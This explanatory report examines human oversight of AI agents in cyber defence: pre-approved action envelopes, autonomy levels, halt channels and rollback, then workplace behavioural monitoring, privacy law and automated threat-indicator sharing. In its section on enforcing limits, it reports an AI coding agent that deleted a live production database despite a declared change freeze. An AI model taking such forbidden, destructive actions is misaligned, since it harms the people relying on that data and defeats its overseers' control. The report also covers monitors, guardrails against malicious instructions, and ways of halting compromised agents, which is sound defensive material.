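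The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber-security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, recommends this approach for AI agents in general. It advises organisations to prevent agents from taking high-impact actions without prior human approval. It also says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, an attacker could mislead it into treating a dangerous step as routine and skipping the check.

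A small simulation gives some support to requiring human approval. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) took a language model's verdicts on 73 attack cases and compared ways of acting on them. When a simulated person reviewed every alert, the defence contained 32 attacks, in a median time of 28.7 minutes. In another version, the software isolated a machine whenever the model was at least 80% confident of an attack, closed alerts the model judged benign and sent the rest to a person. This version was faster, with a median of 8.9 minutes, but contained only 17 attacks. It also took 16 automatic actions a day, two of them against harmless activity. Raising the required confidence to 95% barely helped, as 1.3 of the 14 actions a day were still wrong.

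The automatic version missed attacks partly because the model closed real alerts. An organisation could therefore let software isolate machines but leave people to decide which alerts to dismiss. This would keep much of the speed, but it would also bring back much of the reviewing, which automation had cut from 76 reviews a day to 6.

Human approval is weakest as a control when an attack moves faster than a person can approve a response. It is also hard to say which actions are consequential enough to need approval. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), in its advice on AI in cyber defence, recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions" but permits autonomous actions that are narrow, preapproved and reversible. Isolating a laptop fits both descriptions, because it changes the laptop's state but is narrow, reversible and can be approved in advance.

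### The case for limits set beforehand

With an action envelope, people decide in advance, when they have time to think and consult others. During working hours, the security team can ask the payroll department about its deadlines and test whether an isolated machine reconnects properly, which an analyst alone on duty at two in the morning cannot do.

In *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (Gibson, 2026), Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the firm Dariel, would rather people set policy and approve the most important decisions than approve every step. Slankamenac thinks an organisation's leaders should name the processes that must not be interrupted. Elsewhere, they should accept that perhaps 1% or 2% of automatic actions will be mistakes that someone has to reverse by hand. At 16 actions a day, 2% is about one mistake every three days. The software in the simulation made two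 mistakes a day, so it would need much narrower limits.

A supervisor with a live veto who sees the software isolate the wrong machine can reconnect it. A later audit comes too late for that machine, but it can reveal patterns in the mistakes. If most of the month's mistakes involved engineers' laptops, for example, the organisation can take those laptops out of the envelope.

### The case for full delegation

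In *Autonomous AI Defense*, Aubley (2026) argues that defenders can keep up with attackers only if AI detects and repairs intrusions without waiting for human approval at every step. Aubley is chief executive of the security company Sevii and has a commercial interest in this conclusion. But the argument has some force, particularly the point that a team can spend months writing playbooks that are obsolete when finished. An envelope that lists permitted responses could go out of date in the same way, whereas an agent that reasons about each case might find an unlisted one that works.

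People without a product to sell have made similar arguments. In a 2023 position paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, *Checkmate, cyber security?*, Bosch, Fransen and colleagues suggested that autonomous defence might become the only way to fend off AI attackers. Computer Weekly reports that Britain's NCSC envisages defensive agents that may not need human intervention to find weaknesses and defend against them. Delegation may also appeal to small organisations with nobody on duty at night, because an attack would otherwise often go unanswered until morning.

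However, almost nobody defends unlimited delegation. Aubley would let systems act autonomously within wide limits but still have people approve isolating, restarting or patching high-value systems, with different rules for workstations, servers and critical infrastructure. Bosch and colleagues thought that false positives would have to fall to nearly zero before people could be taken out of the loop, and wanted operators to be able to intervene at probably every stage.

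A model can classify alerts well and still act too readily, so better models do not settle whether human control can be set in advance. *OpenSec* describes a model that classifies 94% of alerts correctly but carries out containment on 97% of them, including those it should have ignored. In practice, the disagreement is mostly about how wide the range of pre-approved actions should be and who may change it.

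### Which actions belong inside the envelope?

Ghanem proposes five criteria for deciding this:

- Consequence is how much harm the action does if it is wrong.
- Reversibility is whether, and how quickly, the organisation can undo it. Ghanem considers this the most important criterion.
- Time-criticality is high when the decision cannot wait for a competent person to review it.
- Verifiability is high when something independent of the acting software can check the result, such as a fixed test or a second model that makes different mistakes.
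- Adversarial exposure is high when an opponent can influence the information behind the action, or when the action changes the defence system itself.

A rule then gives each kind of action a maximum level on Ghanem's autonomy scale.

| Maximum level | Conditions |
|---|---|
| L4, full autonomy | Easy to reverse, low consequence, easy to verify and low adversarial exposure |
| L3, bounded autonomy | Too urgent for review, and either easy to reverse or easy to verify; or meets all but one of the L4 conditions |
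| L2, approval of each action | High consequence or hard to reverse, with enough time for an informed review |
| L1, advice only | Hard to verify, and either high consequence or high adversarial exposure |
| Always a human decision | Changing the envelope, accepting the remaining risk, retraining or replacing a model, disabling a control, signing off an incident |

Ghanem applies the rule to many actions, including the three below, but gives only the resulting levels. The ratings here are one plausible set that would produce those levels.

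| | Block an address until a set time | Isolate a production server | Retrain a detector on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | Usually low | High | High |
| Reversibility | High, because the block ends by itself | High only with tested automatic restoration | Partial |
| Time-criticality | High | Often high | Low |
| Verifiability | Partial | Low during an attack | Partial |
| Adversarial exposure | High | High | High |
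| Ghanem's maximum level | L3 | L3 with tested automatic restoration, otherwise L2 | The accountable owner decides first, then L2 |

Blocking an address is urgent and easy to undo, so software can do it without asking first. Blocking does not qualify for L4 because attackers can influence which addresses look hostile. Ghanem therefore limits how many addresses the software may block and adds an audit of a sample of the blocks afterwards. If the software wrongly blocks the address of the clerk's payroll provider for half an hour, the clerk can probably still send the file that morning.

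A production server is one the business uses for real work. Isolating it may be just as urgent, but other people depend on it. The software's authority to act alone depends on whether the organisation has tested automatic restoration, which someone can check long before an attack.

Retraining a detector is rarely urgent, and a mistake affects every later decision. The organisation can reinstall the old version, but this does not undo the attacks the new one missed. Attackers may also have planted some of the new data. Ghanem wants the accountable owner to sign off the change after an independent party has tested the detector on data not used in training. The team should also add known examples that would reveal tampering.

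The rule has a gap, because an action can meet the conditions for more than one level. Isolating a server during a fast attack is urgent and, if the organisation has tested restoration, reversible, which allows L3. It is also hard to verify and high in consequence, which points to L1. Ghanem assigns L3, which implies that the more permissive row takes precedence. A hospital might reasonably give precedence to the stricter row for its records server. Ghanem also leaves each organisation to define "high" and "low", so two hospitals could follow the same rule and reach different levels.

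An urgent action may also be hard both to reverse and to verify. Under the rule, software may not take such an action alone, and there is no time to ask anyone. Ghanem accepts that the software therefore cannot take it.

### Writing the envelope down

Kang and colleagues offer a more formal version, SecODD, which borrows from the regulation of self-driving cars. A car's "operational design domain" is the set of conditions in which it may drive itself, such as motorways in dry weather. The equivalent for cyber defence is a set of permitted combinations:

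ODD_sec ⊆ A × T × D × P

- A is the kind of asset, such as a laptop, a server or an account.
- T is the time window, such as supervised working hours or scheduled maintenance.
- D is the sensitivity of the data involved.
- P is the response, such as throttling a connection or isolating a machine.

The multiplication signs denote every possible combination of the four, and the envelope (ODD_sec) consists of those the organisation has authorised. In Kang and colleagues' example, a company allows its software to isolate individual non-production machines but forbids it to revoke credentials across the whole organisation. The company also excludes maintenance and migration periods. If the software has no current information about planned changes, it may only advise.

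The software is always in one of four control states:

- In the advisory state, it proposes an action and a person decides.
- In the reversible state, it may take actions that the organisation can undo within a set time.
- In the high-impact state, it may take serious actions that people have authorised beforehand, and a person must review each one afterwards.
- In the halt state, the organisation suspends the software and cuts its authority to a minimum.

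Kang and colleagues also turn oversight into a number, the probability that a qualified person can override the software in time:

P_int(s, t) = Pr[qualified override within τ_O | s, t]

Here s is the control state, t is the moment and τ_O is the time allowed for an override. Suppose τ_O is ten minutes. In drills, someone qualified steps in within that time in 18 of 20 tests by day but only 9 of 20 at night, so P_int is 0.90 by day and 0.45 at night. The organisation could narrow the envelope at night, but that is when an automatic response is most useful. Paying for a better night shift would avoid this trade-off.

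The number can overstate how much protection people provide. Kang and colleagues would estimate it from on-call records, logs of who acknowledged an alert and checks that the override works, but none of these measure whether the person would recognise a mistake. If analysts recognise 80% of wrong isolations, the chance that someone reverses one in time falls to 0.72 by day and 0.36 at night.

The scheme has four engineering requirements. The system must record its inputs, software versions, commands and overrides in a log that the agent cannot alter. The people on duty must be able to understand an action and override it in time, and the most serious actions need two approvals. Every reversible action needs a rehearsed rollback. Staff need at least two independent channels for halting the software.

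### A migration mistaken for ransomware

Kang and colleagues test the scheme on an invented case. The software detects a critical server renaming a large number of files, as ransomware does when it encrypts them. It isolates the server, ends users' sessions and freezes the account that the server's programs run under. But the renaming was an approved bulk migration, and customers lose a service.

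Three of their four checks pass, because the logs are complete, a qualified person was able to override the action in time, and the rollback works. The envelope check fails because nobody had given the software the migration dates. Kang and colleagues assign the main responsibility to the organisation running the software, which did not connect its calendar of planned changes to its defences. They also assign some to the supplier, whose product was too sensitive to unusual but harmless activity, and some to the provider that delivers the logs.

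They propose a score for the share that falls on the organisation:

L = α × [outside the envelope] + β × (1 − P_int) + γ × [due-care conditions broken]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. A policymaker would choose the weights α, β and γ. With all three weights at 1, a P_int of 0.9 and no other failure of due care, the migration case scores 1.1. If nobody could have intervened in time, it would score 2. The score is meant to organise an investigation, not to set damages.

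The case seems more serious by their own definitions than they conclude. They treat the response as reversible, but elsewhere they list freezing such an account on a critical system as an example of a high-impact action. They also require two approvals for serious actions that affect customer-facing systems. On that reading, the human-control check fails too, because nobody approved anything beforehand.

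In a second scenario, a clock drifts after maintenance and employees' one-time login codes stop working. The software wrongly classifies the failures as an attack on passwords and revokes credentials across the organisation. Both the envelope check and the human-control check fail, because the software alerts someone only after it has acted. Kang and colleagues would remove this power and have the software slow down logins or ask for extra proof of identity instead.

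Kang and colleagues evaluated their rules only analytically, by applying them to two scenarios they had written themselves. They did not measure any deployed system, and they say that the thresholds and weights still need calibrating with data from real SOCs. The scenarios show that the checks can help diagnose a failure afterwards, but not that an organisation using them would have fewer failures.

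### Making the software keep to the limits

Limits set in advance need more than an instruction to the agent. In a 2025 incident that Ghanem describes, an AI coding agent deleted a live production database even though its users had declared a freeze on changes. The users recovered the data from a snapshot. The company behind the product then separated test data from live data automatically and added a mode in which the agent could plan but not act.

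*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) applies the same idea to defence. The language model can only choose from a closed list of actions. Ordinary software then builds the command from a template and checks each part, including the target, before sending it. In a live test with three attack sequences, the model sometimes named its target imprecisely or drifted from the intended action, and the checks caught both kinds of error before any command was sent. A separate filter caught 94.5% of the malicious instructions in a test collection, up from 25%, but the closed list remains necessary because some still got through.

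*PocketAgents* reports 18 test runs of a similar design, 13 of which ended in containment. In the other five, the agent produced either a badly formed report, which could not trigger an action, or a valid decision not to act. The test is small, but it shows that the software can do its job within the limits.

### When undoing the action does not undo the harm

Most of these schemes give software more freedom when an action is reversible, but reconnecting a machine does not reverse everything that happened while it was offline. An automatic action is safely reversible only if:

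noticing + review + restoration < time until the mistake does harm

The clerk's laptop passes this test easily, because the night shift has hours to reconnect it. If the software isolates a hospital's records server instead, a ward might report the problem after ten minutes, the review might take another ten and restoration five. A doctor who needed a patient's allergy record within fifteen minutes would not get it in time, even if the rollback worked perfectly.

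Power grids raise the same difficulty. Reconnecting a substation to its data network may take seconds, but it does not undo a power cut that spread while operators could not see or control the equipment. Ghanem says the framework covers software, and that physical systems need separate treatment because their effects are often irreversible.

Rehearsing rollbacks in advance partly addresses this problem. Kang and colleagues propose suspending the software's authority over an action if a rehearsal fails or takes too long. But they time recovery from the start of the rollback, which leaves out the time before anyone notices the mistake. By that measure, the hospital's rollback took five minutes, although staff were without records for 25. A better rehearsal would measure time from when the software acts and include the staff who depend on the server.

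An expiry time helps because it ends a mistaken isolation even if nobody notices the mistake. If the isolation ended automatically after ten minutes, the doctor would have the record in time, but a real intruder would also regain access to the server. The system should therefore alert an analyst well before the isolation expires, though the outcome still depends on how well the night shift responds. For some servers, it is safer to leave isolation out of the envelope and allow a narrower action, such as blocking connections from one suspicious machine.

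Organisations can sometimes make an action more reversible. In a summary of his framework for the training organisation SANS, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser gives the example of an agent that removes fraudulent emails. If the agent quarantines emails instead of deleting them, an administrator can restore any removed by mistake, so the agent can handle routine removals alone.

*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a system that may take only reversible actions on its own and must attach a script to undo each one. It first tries the action on a simulated copy of the network to catch mistakes, such as isolating the only server that translates website names into addresses. These safeguards can fail if the copy omits a recent change or the undo script is wrong. The agent writes that script itself, so someone should test it as well. The system also classes cutting off a live session as reversible,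 although the user may lose unsaved work.

### Cases nobody foresaw

The people who write an envelope cannot consider every case carefully. With 20 kinds of asset, four time windows, four levels of data sensitivity and the seven responses that Kang and colleagues list, there are 2,240 combinations. The migration case shows that a single missing date can matter.

The usual reply is to forbid whatever the organisation has not explicitly allowed. The six agencies similarly recommend that agents stop and ask a person when they are uncertain. These rules prevent some strange mistakes, but they also make the software wait during a new kind of attack, when Aubley would most want it to act. They also protect only against gaps the software can detect. If the calendar of planned changes is missing only one migration, the software has no reason to stop.

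Kang and colleagues allow some flexibility in the other direction. The system can temporarily isolate a production server that the envelope normally protects if there are strong signs of ransomware and recent confirmation that the system's information is trustworthy. But the migration looked like ransomware too, so this exception could allow the same mistake. They would require two independent signs of ransomware before containment, which should help with accidents but less with an attacker who deliberately imitates both.

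An envelope can also allow a disaster made up of individually permitted actions. A rule that lets the software isolate any laptop also lets it isolate all 1,000. Kang and colleagues identify the lack of a limit on how many actions the software can take as one cause of the mass lockout in their second scenario. A cap of, say, ten laptops an hour would limit the damage from a mistaken detector, but in a real outbreak the eleventh infected laptop would stay connected until someone raised the cap. Reaching the cap seems a sensible point to call a person, because ten isolations in an hour mean that either the attack or the mistake is serious.

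### Why envelopes widen

Ghanem expects people to gradually drop out of the loop, because an approval step looks like a bottleneck once the software is usually right. A serious attack that the software was not allowed to stop would add to the pressure to remove that step. The six agencies describe a related problem in which an organisation checks an agent's permissions only at installation, while other systems gradually come to rely on the agent. Informal arrangements make such changes hard to notice. Zeltser's *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (2026) cites a survey in which 39% of organisations said their use of AI for security was informal, with no policy.

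Zeltser proposes a table with a row for each security workflow in which an AI's mistakes could do serious harm. Each row records how independently the AI may act, who is accountable for it, where a person can approve or undo its actions, what harm remains possible and when the permission expires. It also lists events that trigger a review before that date, such as a new version of the model or the removal of two legitimate emails in a quarter. The six agencies also say that agents should not be able to change their own privileges.

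Expiry dates force someone to look again, but renewal can become as automatic as any other approval, so it helps to require evidence that the software is reliable. If software makes no mistakes in n actions, one can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n, provided that the actions are typical and independent of one another. Showing an error rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 faultless actions. Software that isolates 16 laptops a day could reach that number in under three weeks, but software that isolates a production server twice a year would need 150 years. For rare and serious actions, an organisation has to rely on drills and should be slower to widen the envelope.

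### Stopping the software during an attack

Every version of bounded autonomy needs a way to stop the software. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC's advice for organisations using AI agents includes being able to halt them rapidly. But an attacker may want the defence system switched off during an attack, and could try to trigger the halt directly or provoke so many wrong isolations that staff switch it off themselves.

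Ghanem argues that the halt must work from outside the system, because an attacker who has corrupted the software may have corrupted its internal checks too. A simple independent program could trigger the halt when, say, isolations exceed a fixed number, but a person has to set that number and be accountable for it. The halt also needs its own login and network connection, as Cloudflare's outage showed.

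Kang and colleagues ask for two independent halt channels but do not make clear whether either one is enough or staff must use both. Suppose each channel fails 5% of the time and an attacker has a 5% chance of taking over each one. If either is enough, a legitimate halt fails only 0.25% of the time, but an attacker can force one 9.75% of the time. If staff must use both, the two figures swap. An organisation that mainly fears runaway software should let either channel work, and one that mainly fears sabotage should require both.

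A halt also does less harm if it leaves some defences running. Kang and colleagues propose reducing the software's authority to a minimum and making sure the change opens no new route for an attacker. The six agencies likewise recommend designs that keep part of the system working when another part fails. In the migration case, staff could suspend the ransomware playbook while the software kept blocking known malware.

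The organisation also has to decide whether halting the software undoes the actions it has already taken. If a halt releases every isolated machine, it releases those the attacker controls along with those isolated by mistake. If it leaves them all isolated, the mistakes that prompted the halt continue until someone reverses them. The safer default is probably to keep the machines isolated and let staff release them one at a time, starting with those people cannot do without, such as a hospital's records server.

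## Who oversees the continuous monitoring of people's behaviour?

An action envelope limits what defence software may do to a clerk's laptop, but the software has usually been recording the clerk for months before it takes any action. Nobody approves that recording event by event, and nearly all the people recorded have done nothing wrong.

### From a login to a lost account

Vendors sell this behavioural monitoring as user and entity behaviour analytics. Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)* describes the version in Sentinel, the company's SIEM platform. Sentinel's UEBA reads sign-in logs, changes to accounts and permissions, activity in Microsoft's cloud, and Windows events such as a failed login or a program starting. It combines these with directory records that can include each person's job title, manager and phone number.

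Sentinel then compares each action with several baselines. Microsoft gives a separate look-back period for each comparison, including these:

| Comparison | Days of history |
|---|---|
| Has this person done this before? | 180 |
| Is it uncommon for this person? | 10 |
| Is it uncommon among this person's peers? | 180 |
| Is it uncommon in the whole organisation? | 180 |

The "peers" are up to 20 colleagues whom the software ranks by shared security groups and mailing lists, giving more weight to small groups. If the clerk's laptop starts an administrator's tool at two in the morning, that is unusual for the clerk and for other clerks, but perhaps not for the organisation, because the IT department uses the same tool. The software scores the event from 0 (harmless) to 10 (highly abnormal).

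A second Microsoft product, Purview Insider Risk Management, looks for staff who might harm their employer through malice or carelessness. *Employees as Risks* (Christl, 2024) reports that it can draw on sources such as files, email, chat, web browsing and building-entry badges, and that it lets employers record the screens of employees they select. Christl works for the Austrian research group Cracked Labs, and a fund of Vienna's Chamber of Labour, which represents employees, supported the study. The study examines manuals and marketing material, so it shows what the products can do but not how employers use them.

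Microsoft's *Help dynamically mitigate risks with Adaptive Protection* explains how a score can lead to someone losing access. Purview scores the severity of risky activity, and 67 to 100 counts as high. Under the quick set-up, a person reaches the "elevated" risk level after three high-severity sequences within a week. A sequence is a chain of steps that looks like taking data out of the company. The sign-in system can then block that person from Microsoft's office applications, so they can't open email or shared files even though their account still exists. The risk level lasts seven days by default, and longer if the person meets the criteria again.

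The quick set-up covers every user, but the blocking rule starts in a report-only mode that locks nobody out until an administrator chooses to enforce it. This is a better default than the one for Defender's attack disruption. More worryingly, an administrator can turn off the setting that normally removes the risk level when an analyst dismisses the alert, so the restrictions could continue after a person had decided that the alert was wrong.

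### Four or five insiders and a hundred colleagues

Suppose a company has 10,000 staff, of whom five are malicious insiders. Its monitoring system catches 90% of insiders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags four or five insiders and about 100 innocent people, so only about 4% of those flagged are guilty. The base-rate problem applies here too, and each false alarm puts a named colleague under suspicion.

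The 1% figure is also incomplete without a time period. If 1% were the monthly rate and the errors fell on people at random, the system would wrongly flag about 1,100 different people in a year. In documentation that Christl quotes, Microsoft calls anomalies "notoriously very noisy" and says that a single one is not a strong sign of malicious behaviour.

These systems probably wrongly flag some groups more than others, though there seems to be little public evidence on this. Christl argues that they can produce skewed data and arbitrary suspicion, but a study of manuals can't measure differences between groups. The systems' design gives some reason for concern about people returning from time away. Microsoft classes an account as dormant after 180 days without use, which would include the account of someone returning from seven months of parental leave. Someone back from a two-week holiday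 has almost no history in the ten-day comparison.

An acceptable average error rate can hide large differences between groups. If 500 of the 10,000 staff work nights and the system wrongly flags 5% of them, they make up 25 of the 100 innocent people flagged, although they are a twentieth of the workforce. The error rate for everyone else is about 0.8%. An employer could check for this by comparing the share of dismissed alerts across shifts, departments and types of contract. To check for differences by ethnicity or disability, it would need to hold more sensitive data about the people it is trying to protect.

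### Who reads the file?

Microsoft Purview separates its reviewers into roles. According to Christl, analysts see alerts and cases, investigators can also open the underlying files and messages, and administrators decide what the system looks for. Microsoft also offers a single role that combines all three, which it presents as the easiest way to get started. Christl objects that this undermines the company's own safeguards, though a small firm may have only one person to do the work.

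Reviewers may learn a lot about someone who is barely under suspicion. One of Microsoft's example cases has a risk score of 25 out of 100 but lists the gambling and "cult" websites that the employee visited. Microsoft has also announced a fuller profile for alerts, which may include a person's earlier alerts and cases and their last working date. A false alarm could then make the same person look more suspicious the next time. Christl warns that reviewers may treat people differently if the system often flags them, even when the accusations regularly prove wrong.

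Any of the 100 innocent people who lose access will notice, but those whose messages an investigator reads and judges harmless may never know. Even for screen recording, the employer can choose whether to tell the employee.

### Better review, less privacy

Fast detection needs broad and constant data about people's ordinary behaviour. Human review of the result protects a clerk from being locked out by mistake, but it also means another person reads about the clerk's conduct.

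In this example, if the software blocked every flagged person for the default week, 100 innocent people would lose up to 700 days of access in total. If investigators reviewed every case before blocking anyone, they might prevent most of that loss, but they would read about the conduct of those 100 people. If each case contained messages with 20 others, the investigators would also see correspondence from up to 2,000 people the system had never flagged. A second reviewer might catch some of the first one's errors, but would double the number of people reading each case.

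Details that help a reviewer judge a case can also reveal the person's identity. Microsoft can replace names with pseudonyms such as "AnonIS8-988", which it says promotes objectivity, but this also hides the person's job title and department. A reviewer who sees that someone has downloaded hundreds of salary records at the end of the month would judge the case better if they knew the person worked in payroll. In a company with two payroll clerks, that fact nearly identifies the person.

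If an AI reviewed alerts first, fewer people would read them. Microsoft's Triage Agent ranks alerts by priority, but its dashboard shows real names even when masking is on. An employer could let an AI close the weakest alerts without human review, but then nobody would notice if it closed a genuine one.

The conflict is smaller if the employer decides separately whether to contain a threat and whether to identify the user. Software can suspend an account or isolate a laptop without anyone knowing whose it is. Attacks move fast enough to justify quick containment, but the user's name can usually wait. The separation won't always last, because a clerk who can't log in will probably ring the help desk and give a name.

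### From security to discipline

Purview can import poor performance reviews, demotions and performance improvement plans from personnel systems, as signs that an employee may be "disgruntled". This could be useful, since some insiders act on a grievance. But Christl points out that people with poor reviews then receive extra scrutiny, and closer scrutiny finds more violations even when behaviour is the same. If two employees each break a minor rule ten times a year, and monitoring catches 10% of the first employee's violations and 50% of the second's, the first will have one violation on record and the second will have five.

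Employers can also use security information for discipline. Another example case from Microsoft includes an earlier "possible HR violation" that a reviewer had confirmed as a breach of policy. Some software doesn't separate the two purposes. Christl describes a product from the American company Teramind that scores employees for risk and sorts their activities into "productive" and "unproductive". Christl regards the wider trend as function creep, the gradual use of a system for purposes beyond its original one. The study doesn't show how often employers discipline people using security data.

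The data may also leave the company. Northeastern University researchers examined workplace monitoring platforms, a broader category than security tools, and found that the platforms shared workers' email data with up to six third parties.

Christl cites research suggesting that people under surveillance speak more cautiously, look up less information and trust their employer less. This could also harm security, because a clerk who expects punishment may not report clicking on a fraudulent link, and that report might be the SOC's earliest warning.

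### European limits

In the leading European case, a private company in Romania recorded an employee's Yahoo Messenger conversations in real time, confronted him with a 45-page transcript of messages with his brother and fiancée, and dismissed him for using company resources for personal purposes. The European Court of Human Rights held by eleven votes to six that this had violated his right to private life and correspondence (*Monitoring of an employee’s electronic communications amounted to a breach*, 2017).

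European Court of Human Rights' *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, the full judgment, tells national authorities to consider:

- whether the employer gave clear notice before the monitoring began
- how much it monitored, for how long, and how many people saw the results
- whether it had legitimate reasons, which must be weightier for reading content than for recording the flow of messages
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked
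- what happened to the employee, and whether the employer used the results for its stated aim
- what safeguards the employee had

The employee must also be able to go to court. Counting how many people see the results implies that human review is part of the intrusion, even when it makes the decision fairer.

The Romanian courts had cited possible damage to IT systems and the loss of trade secrets. The European court called these reasons theoretical, because there was no suggestion that this employee had exposed the company to either. An employer who reads someone's messages therefore probably needs a more specific reason than "cyber security". The judgment is less of an obstacle to collecting login records, which reveal less than messages do. It also leaves each country wide discretion over how it regulates monitoring at work.

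The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) accepts network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data, but only as far as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. This makes constant monitoring easier to justify for a server administrator than for 10,000 staff. The GDPR also lets member states add their own rules for employment. It restricts significant decisions that software makes alone, which could arguably include locking an employee out of work applications for a week.

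Employers must also carry out an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Christl reports Microsoft's position that nothing inherent in its products requires an assessment, because the need for one depends on how the customer configures them. This position is legally convenient for Microsoft, but it is reasonable, since an employer could use the same product to watch three administrators or the entire staff. Continuous profiling of a whole workforce would almost certainly need an assessment.

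Consultation can give employees a say before the recording starts. In Germany, an employer with a works council, a body elected by the staff, generally needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. Christl advises works councils to negotiate the details of these systems carefully. The two sides can settle which data the employer collects and whether managers may see it. An analyst handling a single alert has no power to reopen those questions.

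The EU AI Act classes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk. It requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system. An insider-risk score kept on an employee over time seems to fit this category. A tool intended only to find stolen accounts is harder to classify, because its maker can say that it evaluates logins, not workers. That argument is much weaker if the employer uses the tool's output to judge staff.

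### The United States

The United States has no general federal law that requires employers to show that monitoring is necessary or proportionate. Federal wiretapping law has broad exceptions for consent and business use, so companies can usually monitor their own systems. Some states require employers to give notice, and California now also regulates how they may use the results.

Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that Gavin Newsom signed four workplace AI laws on 30 September 2026. One of them, SB 947, bars employers from disciplining or dismissing workers based solely on an automated system's output. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with other information. The bill set a start date of 1 July 2027, according to Allwork.Space.

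The California Legislature's *SB 947*, a late legislative analysis, shows how human review can conflict with privacy. A reviewer may consult personnel files, peer reviews and interviews with witnesses. If a security score wrongly accuses a clerk of stealing data, the bill protects the clerk by having someone read the clerk's personnel file and perhaps question colleagues. That is much better than dismissal by software, but it still intrudes on the clerk's privacy. The same version of the bill gives workers a right to the last 12 months of their own data that the system primarily used.

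The law may also fail to cover the fastest harm, which is being locked out of an account. It covers discipline and dismissal, and an employer could argue that blocking an account for a week is a security measure rather than either of these.

California's 2026 bill also differs from Europe on when employers must notify workers. Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026) explains that an earlier bill would have made employers tell workers before using such a system. Newsom vetoed it, partly because he considered this requirement too burdensome, and the 2026 bill as introduced required notice only after the employer had used the system in a disciplinary decision. In *Bărbulescu*, the warning had to come before the monitoring began.

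A second Californian law, AB 1883, prohibits AI surveillance tools that infer workers' emotions, with some exemptions. Employment Practices Solutions' *California Passes New AI Regulations for the Workplace* (2026) counts tools that collect communications as surveillance tools, so the ban might cover software that looks for anger in emails. Christl says IBM has offered such software to financial firms. The EU AI Act also bans most emotion recognition at work, but regulators read that ban as covering only biometric data such as faces and voices, not ordinary text.

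### Which remedies help?

Masking names is easy and discourages idle curiosity, but it often fails. Microsoft says that names still appear in file contents, some activity records and certain exports. Since May 2026, analysts have also been getting access to the prompts that masked users type into AI tools and the replies they receive (Microsoft, 2026). These prompts may well reveal who the user is, for example when a clerk asks a chatbot to help with a letter to a doctor.

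Requiring a second person to consent before unmasking would guard against a first reviewer who is curious or has a grudge. Under the steps Microsoft lists, one administrator can switch masking off in a few clicks, which reveals everyone with a current or past alert. A better design would reveal one name at a time. If a masked review cleared 80 of the 100 innocent people in the example, the second person would have about 25 requests to consider, including the four or five real insiders. That is few enough to read properly, though the second person needs the independence to refuse.

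Short retention limits how far back anyone can look, but it also weakens the defence. Some of Sentinel's comparisons need 180 days of history. Mandiant's median for espionage intrusions is 122 days, so a company that deletes its logs after 90 days would lose the beginning of at least half of them. Six months is therefore a defensible period for many logs. Christl found that Sentinel can search up to seven years of data, a period that would need a separate justification.

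Strictly limiting what monitoring data may be used for probably does the most to prevent misuse, because masking and deletion do little to protect an employee whose manager may lawfully ask for the file. The employer can prohibit using security data in performance reviews, or using performance reviews to raise a security score. It will want an exception for serious misconduct. Someone outside the management line should decide when that exception applies, or its use will gradually become routine.

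Someone also needs to check that these rules are followed. Purview logs what its reviewers and administrators do, and an employer can't switch off the insider-risk log. Christl doubts that employees can trust a company to audit itself, and would give the task to an independent body or to employee representatives. Using representatives would add to the number of people who read the file, although they could check most entries, such as who opened a case and why, without seeing what was in the case.

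People can contest a decision only if they know about it, so the employer should tell them when it has restricted their access and, once secrecy no longer matters, when someone has read their messages. The process for contesting a decision also has to be quick. A court can later compensate a clerk who was wrongly fired, but one who is locked out at two in the morning and has to send the payroll file by nine needs to reach someone who can dismiss the alert before then.

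## What happens to oversight when organisations share data and act on each other's warnings?

If the employer's own software locks the clerk out, someone on the night shift can look up the reason. The reason is harder to find if the employer has blocked the payroll provider's website because another company listed the site's address as hostile. The night shift can lift the block, but the person who judged the address hostile works elsewhere, and the employer may have no way of finding out who it was.

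Organisations share warnings because attackers reuse servers and tools. When one victim identifies an attacker's address, other organisations can protect themselves by blocking it before the attacker reaches them.

### From one victim to thousands of firewalls

Suppose a haulage company finds malware on one of its machines. Its analyst sees that the machine contacted two unfamiliar addresses that day and lists both as hostile. One is the attacker's server, but the other belongs to a payroll provider the company has just started using.

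The company writes up each address as a threat indicator in STIX, a standard format with fields for what to look for, how confident the sender is and when the warning expires. A companion standard, TAXII, governs how computers exchange these records. The names stand for Structured Threat Information eXpression and Trusted Automated eXchange of Indicator Information (The CyberWire, *Automated indicator sharing*).

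The indicator then goes to a sharing body, such as the information sharing and analysis centres that many industries have. The US government also runs a free service, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which began in 2016. CISA's *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS)* (2023) describes the original design, in which software sends most of each indicator to participants immediately. People review only a few fields, to remove personal data unrelated to the threat and to correct invalid entries. This review does not test whether the address is hostile.

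Each recipient sets its own threshold for acting on a warning. Security companies that receive AIS indicators may also use them to protect their customers, so a warning can reach far more organisations than have joined AIS.

| Where the indicator is | What a person could check | What happens under AIS |
|---|---|---|
| The haulage company | Whether the address is really hostile | An analyst may decide, or software may submit it automatically |
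| The sharing body | Whether other evidence supports the listing | Software publishes most fields at once |
| A security provider | Whether its customers need the address | The provider may pass the indicator on, but must keep its markings |
| The clerk's employer | Whether its own staff use the address | Software applies the employer's threshold, then blocks or raises an alert |
| Anywhere, after the block | Whether the warning was wrong | Someone has to notice the block and trace it to the indicator |

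An indicator can therefore travel the whole way without anyone checking it. Even the first step can be automatic. ServiceNow's *Automated sharing of high-risk IOC's with trusted partners* (2026) describes a workflow that sends an indicator to partners if it is a domain name or internet address and its status is "processed". Neither condition obviously requires a person's judgement.

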